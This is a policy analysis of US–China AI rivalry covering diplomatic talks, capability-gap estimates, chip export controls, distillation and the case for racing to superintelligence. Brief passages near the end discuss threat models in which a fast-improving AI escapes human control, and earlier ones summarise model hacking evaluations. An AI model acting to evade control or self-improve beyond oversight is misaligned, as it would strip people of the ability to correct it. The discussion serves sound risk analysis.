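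China's armed forces have clearer aims. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and the Five-Year Plan gives priority to AI-based warfare. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said the People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes to make decisions faster than its adversaries. CSIS describes reports that Chinese-linked firms used AI to track American forces during the war with Iran and sold the results. It also notes that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous spying campaign by hackers affiliated with China, who targeted 30 organisations and broke into several. These uses of AI could be very dangerous, and none of them requires AGI.

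### Did Americans invent the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and he worries that it could come true if enough people act on it. Sheehan warns that officials in Washington are working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the difference is partly cultural. He sees little in China of the heroic story Americans tell, in which one laboratory reaches the frontier and opens a new era for humanity. China's plans, its scattered compute and its refusal of the H200 all support these views.

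Their critics can reply that the test is unfair because it would also mean there is no American race. The United States government has no AGI programme with pooled compute either. The American contest is among private companies, and Chinese companies say they want the same thing. Still, as far as anyone can tell from public sources, the Chinese state is not directing a single dash for superintelligence.

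Amodei's fear of a secret military model is harder to answer, since no published plan would mention one. A large hidden project would have to take chips and engineers from companies already short of chips, so outsiders might well notice. But nobody has a complete count of China's chips. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Huang told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

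Chinese officials also changed how they talked about AI during 2026, though not in the way one would expect in a race. Beijing at first treated Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, according to Lee. It then became concerned that American firms could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this remark with Trump's boasts of American leadership. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that AI threatens party rule and called for tighter control, as Hyams notes.

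Beijing has since proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. Governments restrict exports of technologies they consider strategic, so the comparison with electricity no longer fully describes how Chinese leaders see AI. They appear to fear losing control of AI, and having someone else's AI used against them, more than they hope to dominate the world with it.

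### What the two governments have agreed

| Subject | What officials have announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Beijing announced them in May and both governments in September | One session held in September; the status of the next is unclear |
| A channel for warning of AI incidents | Both governments, September | No published rules |
| Humans in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent, November | Spoken understanding, in no written statement |
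| Military crisis communications (not specific to AI) | China's foreign ministry, September | Memorandum still under negotiation |
| Slowing frontier development | Nothing | No agreement |

Earlier talks between American and Chinese officials on military AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Washington sent mainly technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made no formal agreement.

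MacCarthy and Schonander trace the new talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so they could repair their systems. Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Afterwards Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the leaders had not discussed chip export controls.

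Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful hacking tools, so Bessent's aim should be the easiest one to share. But Chinese companies publish the weights of almost all their models, so terrorists and criminals can get them too. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to press China on this in the talks, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Trump administration also encourages open models. A protocol that doesn't restrict open weights could protect only the models that companies already keep private.

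Specialists disagreed over how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. The technology analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on cyberattacks, biological weapons and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even Triolo's proposal was too ambitious. They proposed regular meetings where technical experts would compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making its own precautions depend on the other's.

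The two governments chose something close to this modest version. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI dialogue, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. They issued separate statements rather than a joint one, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *Trump-Xi summit analysis* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, The Korea Times'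 *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. The Chinese statement still called it AI.

Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he preferred not to share much with China, which he thought the United States led by at least a year. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide. He said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump later told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reported.

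Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted the alert channel to help prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

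Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would exclude many strikes. Xinhua's account of Xi's words was broader and vaguer. Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

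UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in December. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the military memorandum had also progressed slowly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

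### Calls to slow down

Outside government, support for a deliberate slowdown grew quickly. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace frontier development. Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. Trump dismissed technology leaders' calls for rules to "pace the frontier", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026). On 30 November Amodei and Altman said in new essays that their companies had slowed some internal development in recent months, and Altman said that this had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Amodei proposed a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help.

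Senior Chinese figures rejected the call the same week, at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but would leave the rest of the industry alone. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, as it does for airlines.

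These speakers are advisers who did not speak for the government, but their position matches its record. China has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and in May Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. Chinese leaders seem willing to restrict what AI systems do, particularly where the party's control is at stake. They have shown no sign of accepting a limit on how fast Chinese companies improve their models. China would have little reason to accept one while it is behind, because the limit would preserve the American lead unless it bound the United States more tightly.

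Hyams, who used to run the job site Indeed and now sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI rules, rejects the claim that any American slowdown would let China win the race. Hyams argues that much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies probably would too. This is partly right, but Chan told Congress that distillation explains only part of the progress and that Chinese laboratories also make real innovations. A one-sided American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies less than American ones, and the gap would shrink.

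### Checking a slowdown

If both governments did want to slow down, each would need a way to check that the other had. They would first have to choose what to limit, and compute is the easiest to measure because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Smuggling, rented computing power in third countries and China's growing production of its own chips all make an accurate count harder. Alibaba is already training its next model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A limit on compute would also become less effective over time, since developers, especially Chinese ones, keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

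Governments could limit capabilities instead and test each model against a threshold. Testers would need access to models that companies have not released, and they would never see a secret military model. Even an honest developer might break the rule by accident. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who chaired the Hong Kong discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it.

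A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still to check, because the work happens on a company's own computers and leaves little trace outside. To see how much of the research AI was doing, inspectors would have to see the research itself, so each side would reveal to its rival the methods it most wants to protect. Trump ruled out this kind of openness in September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A side that cheated undetected for a few months could also gain more if the lead were small.

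Even the understanding on military AI has no checks so far. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much a human has to do. An incident channel would be easier to start. Gong suggested that the two countries begin by agreeing on what an AI accident is and which accidents they must report. Sheehan prefers parallel measures, which each country adopts because it wants them anyway, so neither has to rely on inspecting the other. Biden and Xi's nuclear declarations worked this way. But such measures can't hold back a government that wants to go faster, and in late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing was asking to go slower.

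## How large is the American lead, and do controls preserve it?

The best Chinese AI models are several months behind the best American ones. Estimates published in 2026 ran from less than three months to nine, and most fell between four and eight. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep China behind by restricting sales of advanced chips, and in 2026 officials also turned their attention to distillation. The chip rules have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say by how much because nobody knows how fast they would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

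### Counting a lead in months

Evaluators usually measure the gap backwards, as the number of months since the best American model had the same score as today's best Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis of test data, distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model. The two gaps differ whenever one country is improving faster than the other.

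To give each model a single score, an evaluator has to combine tests of very different difficulty. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

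P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for rating chess players, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. CAISI converts points into months by fitting a trend line through each country's frontier models and comparing the dates. By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

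Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a related method for its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of 8 points, or four months. But by its estimate the frontier had been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier advances in jumps, so points don't convert neatly into months. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens the same day, but the date when American models passed the Chinese score doesn't change.

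### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3 and after

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Two CAISI evaluations from 2026 fit that range. In the spring, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro trailed by eight months. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December.

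Kimi K3 made the lead look much smaller. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to let anyone download its 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the announcement, Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and Sol for seven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

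K3 did worse on other tests. It scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch's difficult mathematics problems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap in hacking ability. The British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

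scaling01 calculated K3's lag in two ways. On Artificial Analysis's index it was about a month and a half behind the nearest American models, or nearly three months when measured between the two countries' trend lines. On Epoch's index the same calculations gave about five months and six. Looking forward, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match the overall score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Another blogger, thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

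By mid-September, newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek then released V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence called this 3 percent gap a record low, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

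A month later the American frontier jumped again when Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). scaling01 had put Fable 5 at 160 in July. If the two scores are comparable, American models gained as much in about five months as they previously had in a year. By 27 November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

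| Source and date (2026) | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight against best closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 to 3 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4 to 6 months |
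| Ahmed, November | Newest Chinese and American models | up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used tasks that are not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On public competition mathematics problems, the scores were 97 and 100. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and once every model scores close to 100, a test no longer measures the differences between them.

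Moonshot's list had similar weaknesses. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the company's 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but 24 of the 35 covered images or work with software tools, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely", but also warned of growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks.

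Results vary widely even within cybersecurity. In November the Israeli security firm A Security tested models on flaws it had planted in web applications built for the purpose, so no model could have trained on them. V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in each run, more than any American model in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But A Security tested no Anthropic models. On a broad set of hacking tests, the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, down from six to ten in earlier tests.

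The date of the estimate matters too, because a backward-looking gap shrinks when China releases a strong model and then grows by a month every month until the next one. By scaling01's central estimate, K3 in July matched the American models of early February. If China had released nothing better, the gap would have passed nine months by late November. China did release newer models, so this only illustrates how quickly an estimate becomes outdated.

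Public tests also cover only models that evaluators can access. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 argues that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July because of legal uncertainty, and that the lead was therefore larger than it looked. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but they have less computing power to build them.

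Those who publish estimates often have a stake in the answer. DeepSeek and Moonshot are selling a product, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy for open models. CAISI is part of a government that says it is winning, though CAISI publishes its method and scores. The better evidence suggests an American lead in general ability of about six months in mid-2026 and somewhat more by December. In particular skills, such as building websites, there may be no lead.

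### Compute

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. Bogaart and colleagues reported that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The 5 percent estimate cited earlier counts compute that Chinese companies own, wherever it is located. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

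New capacity has been growing worldwide by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the American total grew at that rate, it was a seventh of its present size a little over two years ago. On that assumption, China is roughly two years behind in hardware, though its models are less than a year behind.

Epoch's estimates of individual models show the same pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure that Epoch marks as speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, with about 4.2 × 10^24, roughly a sixteenth as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference of about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. More compute doesn't always produce a better model. Elon Musk's xAI used perhaps seven or eight times as much on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored only 147.

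Chinese developers get so close with so little partly because it is easier to follow an approach that an American company has already shown to work. They have also worked hard on efficiency, as Chan told Congress, and some have distilled American models. But even with efficient training, they are short of chips for running models. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model at once, which would matter a great deal in a war or if thousands of AI agents were doing research.

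China does have an advantage in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is of little use without chips, and she considers the supply of advanced chips and memory to be the binding constraint. She is also sceptical that China has an advantage in talent. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

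### The chip rules since 2022

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China any chip that combined high computing speed with the fast connections to other chips that large training runs need. Nvidia responded by designing versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. A year later, the US government widened the rules to cover those versions. It also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 in all, to a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Factories abroad need a licence to make chips for the 13 organisations.

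From November 2023, a company with its headquarters or parent company in China needed a licence for advanced chips even if it took delivery in another country.

The Biden administration issued its broadest export control, the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule extended licensing requirements to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and approved data centres, and covered the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

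This opened an apparently unintended gap. Biden's officials had moved the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into the section of the regulations that the diffusion rule rewrote, and it was no longer clear whether the requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have used the uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. McGuire, the former Biden official, thought such purchases had very likely happened on a large scale, according to investingLive (2026).

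The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, closed the gap on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. But the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that data centres that had already received chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

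Washington was loosening other rules during the same period. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, then relented that summer after Huang's lobbying. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which is several times more powerful than the H20, for a 25 percent fee. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS reviews H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have an American third party test the chips, and check who the customers are and who could use the chips remotely.

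Chinese companies have other ways of gaining access to chips. Some buy smuggled ones, a trade that Amodei calls "rampant". Others rent chips in foreign data centres, which was legal for years because only the customer's work crosses the border. In one arrangement, Chinese firms used more than 2,300 Blackwell chips offshore, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to rented computing power, and sent the bill to the Senate. By late November the United States had tightened its rules on rented chips, Ahmed reported.

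As of December 2026, an American company needs a licence, which it is unlikely to get, to send Nvidia's newest chips to China or to a Chinese company elsewhere. It can apply for permission to sell the H200. Most other countries no longer face the worldwide licensing that Biden planned, so restricted chips can still pass through third countries. Enforcement depends heavily on sellers and data centres knowing who their customers really are.

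### Distillation

Controls on chips do less if a developer can get the results of American computing power without the chips. Much of the computing power that goes into a modern model is used after its initial training on a huge body of text, in a stage called post-training, when the developer has the model attempt problems repeatedly and reinforces what works. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. A developer can skip much of that trial and error through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work.

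According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February, blamed them on DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such operations are hard to spot. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

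It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. scaling01 noticed that they began to improve faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index between August and October 2025, despite having less compute, and suggested distillation as one cause. But scaling01 called this weak evidence, since catching up is easier than leading and the skills in that index are easy to train for. In July, Amodei wrote for Anthropic that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier but not past it. This seems right for the models that companies sell, because a distiller can only copy abilities that it can access.

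The remedies for distillation are less developed than the accusations. Amodei wants the government to deter large-scale distillation, though his July post did not say how. The technology companies that signed an open letter defending open-weight models that month proposed targeted legal and commercial measures. A ban on Chinese models would punish their developers but would not stop them from asking Claude questions. American developers can check identities, watch for accounts that behave alike, and show less of a model's reasoning, but each of these steps also burdens honest customers. Withholding a model altogether works best, and Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. Even then, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks on its own about four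 months later.

### Withhold the chips or sell them?

Amodei bases his case for withholding chips on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Because China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. He regards a ban on chip sales as the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States. His conclusion would still hold if China were only a few months behind.

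The size of the lead became important to him in September, when he argued for slowing frontier development but wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks many people there want the lead to be as large as possible, and that this goal could postpone an American slowdown indefinitely.

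Huang and Sacks argue the opposite, that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia while a ban helps Huawei. Chinese chipmakers have taken a much larger share of their home market since the controls began. But Beijing has been reluctant to let in the H200. Although Chinese companies were willing to depend on Nvidia, their government is unlikely to let them become as dependent as Huang hoped.

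An H200 can train a model as soon as someone installs it, while any damage that sales do to Huawei would take years to show. The sooner decisive AI systems arrive, the weaker Huang's case becomes. The H20 and H200 deals are also a problem for the government's position, because a fee of 15 or 25 percent does nothing to reduce any threat the chips pose to national security.

### Have the controls slowed China down?

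The gap did not keep widening between 2022 and the summer of 2026, as it should have if the controls had steadily held back Chinese AI. By scaling01's trend lines in July, Moonshot's score on Epoch's index was rising by 13.8 points a year and Z.AI's by 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. The best Chinese companies were still some distance behind OpenAI but were improving about as fast. Lea questions how useful the chip restrictions are, given China's gains.

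That conclusion goes too far, because the controls only partly restricted Chinese companies' access to chips for most of this period. These companies legally bought slower Nvidia chips until late 2023 and the H20 after that. They also rented chips abroad, and some probably bought Blackwells through subsidiaries. Developers can also keep using old chips for years. The gap could have stayed constant because the controls did nothing, or because they held back a rival that would otherwise have caught up.

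The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls matter. They pay smugglers' prices for chips and rent machines abroad, and they wanted H200s even though their own government opposed it. Companies with enough chips would not go to this trouble.

But Chinese companies are short of chips partly because they have much less money to spend, not only because of the controls. Access to chips also doesn't guarantee a strong model. The French company Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about 135 on Epoch's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached four months earlier.

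Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. Chinese companies would have had more Nvidia chips, and perhaps less reason to make their models efficient. Huawei would have had fewer customers and might have been further from making good chips now. The extra Nvidia chips would have helped Chinese AI, but the other differences might have hurt it, and benchmarks can't separate these effects. Ahmed links the wider gap in November to the controls and the crackdown on distillation, but it appeared just as Anthropic released a much better model, so it could reflect faster American progress rather than slower Chinese progress.

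A large sale of H200s would come closer to a test. If Chinese companies received many of the chips and their models caught up with American ones a year or so later, Amodei's case would look much stronger. So far Beijing has prevented such a sale.

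## Does the argument for getting there first hold up?

Many Americans who want to protect the lead over China at almost any cost believe that something terrible would follow from losing it. Their case for building superintelligence first needs five claims to be true together:

1. Very powerful AI is near.
2. The first country to have it will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. If the United States does not get there first, China will, and it will use the advantage badly.
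4. No agreement can prevent this.
5. Racing does not add more danger than it removes.

The first claim is probably true, and the second could be true if AI speeds up research enormously. The last two are the weakest. How dangerous a race becomes, and whether anyone can stop it, depend heavily on what each country expects the other to do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument in a similar way and at first grant most of it. They count a country as racing to AGI only when its decisions about AI are driven mainly by the wish to get there before others, so that it avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. A government that buys AI for its hospitals is not racing in this sense. Both authors also worked with Rendall on the 2026 paper about the risks of an AI race, so neither work is independent support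 for the other.

### A decisive lead

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have since moved much closer, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they change anything. This objection does little to weaken the first claim, but it does weaken the second, because a country has to build weapons before it can use them to dominate others.

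*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a lead in AI could turn into military dominance. With what the paper calls subnuclear dominance, a country could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also remove the nuclear deterrent. AI might find hidden submarines, locate every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that stops any retaliation. The paper compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

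They think a country could get that far ahead by using AI to do AI research. Suppose a system works at 100 times the pace of a human researcher and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

At that speed, a six-month lead, roughly what the United States had in mid-2026, would be worth about five years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, in which the coalition had a lead of at least 20 years. For a six-month lead to match that, progress would have to speed up at least fortyfold, and the gains would have to reach weapons as quickly as they reached software.

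The usual reply, set out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, is that an intelligence explosion would keep widening the gap. America's much larger stock of chips strengthens this reply, because running thousands of AI researchers at once takes many chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step forward would bring dominance. They suggest that a country with level-30 AI might defeat one with level-15 AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. The leader would have to stay far ahead while its rivals distilled its models, sabotaged its data centres or stole its weights. In 2025, AI companies generally ranked at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would keep out a determined attack by a powerful state. In one of the studies Hatz reviewed, Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and concluded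 that even security that strict would leave rival AI teams close behind.

A very fast takeoff could also leave nobody in charge. The winner can dominate others only if it controls its own AI, and control becomes harder as development speeds up. Hendrycks and colleagues take the prospect of a strategic monopoly seriously, but they also expect that people would probably lose control of an AI allowed to improve itself at full speed. The fast takeoff that best supports the second claim therefore also makes the fifth least believable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base *The Manhattan Trap* on this tension, arguing that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive and states put survival first, a race makes great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely.

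### What China would do with it

The third claim combines two predictions. One is that China would win if the United States did not. Public evidence does not show the Chinese state racing to build superintelligence, and Chinese companies are still some months behind with far less compute. But the prediction only requires that China would eventually build it if the United States held back, which is harder to dismiss. Much depends on how long the United States held back. A three-month pause would not use up a six-month lead, but a pause of several years probably would.

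The other prediction is that China would use its victory badly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and China already has a one-party state and an extensive surveillance system. In the US, voters can at least remove a leader, and courts can restrain one.

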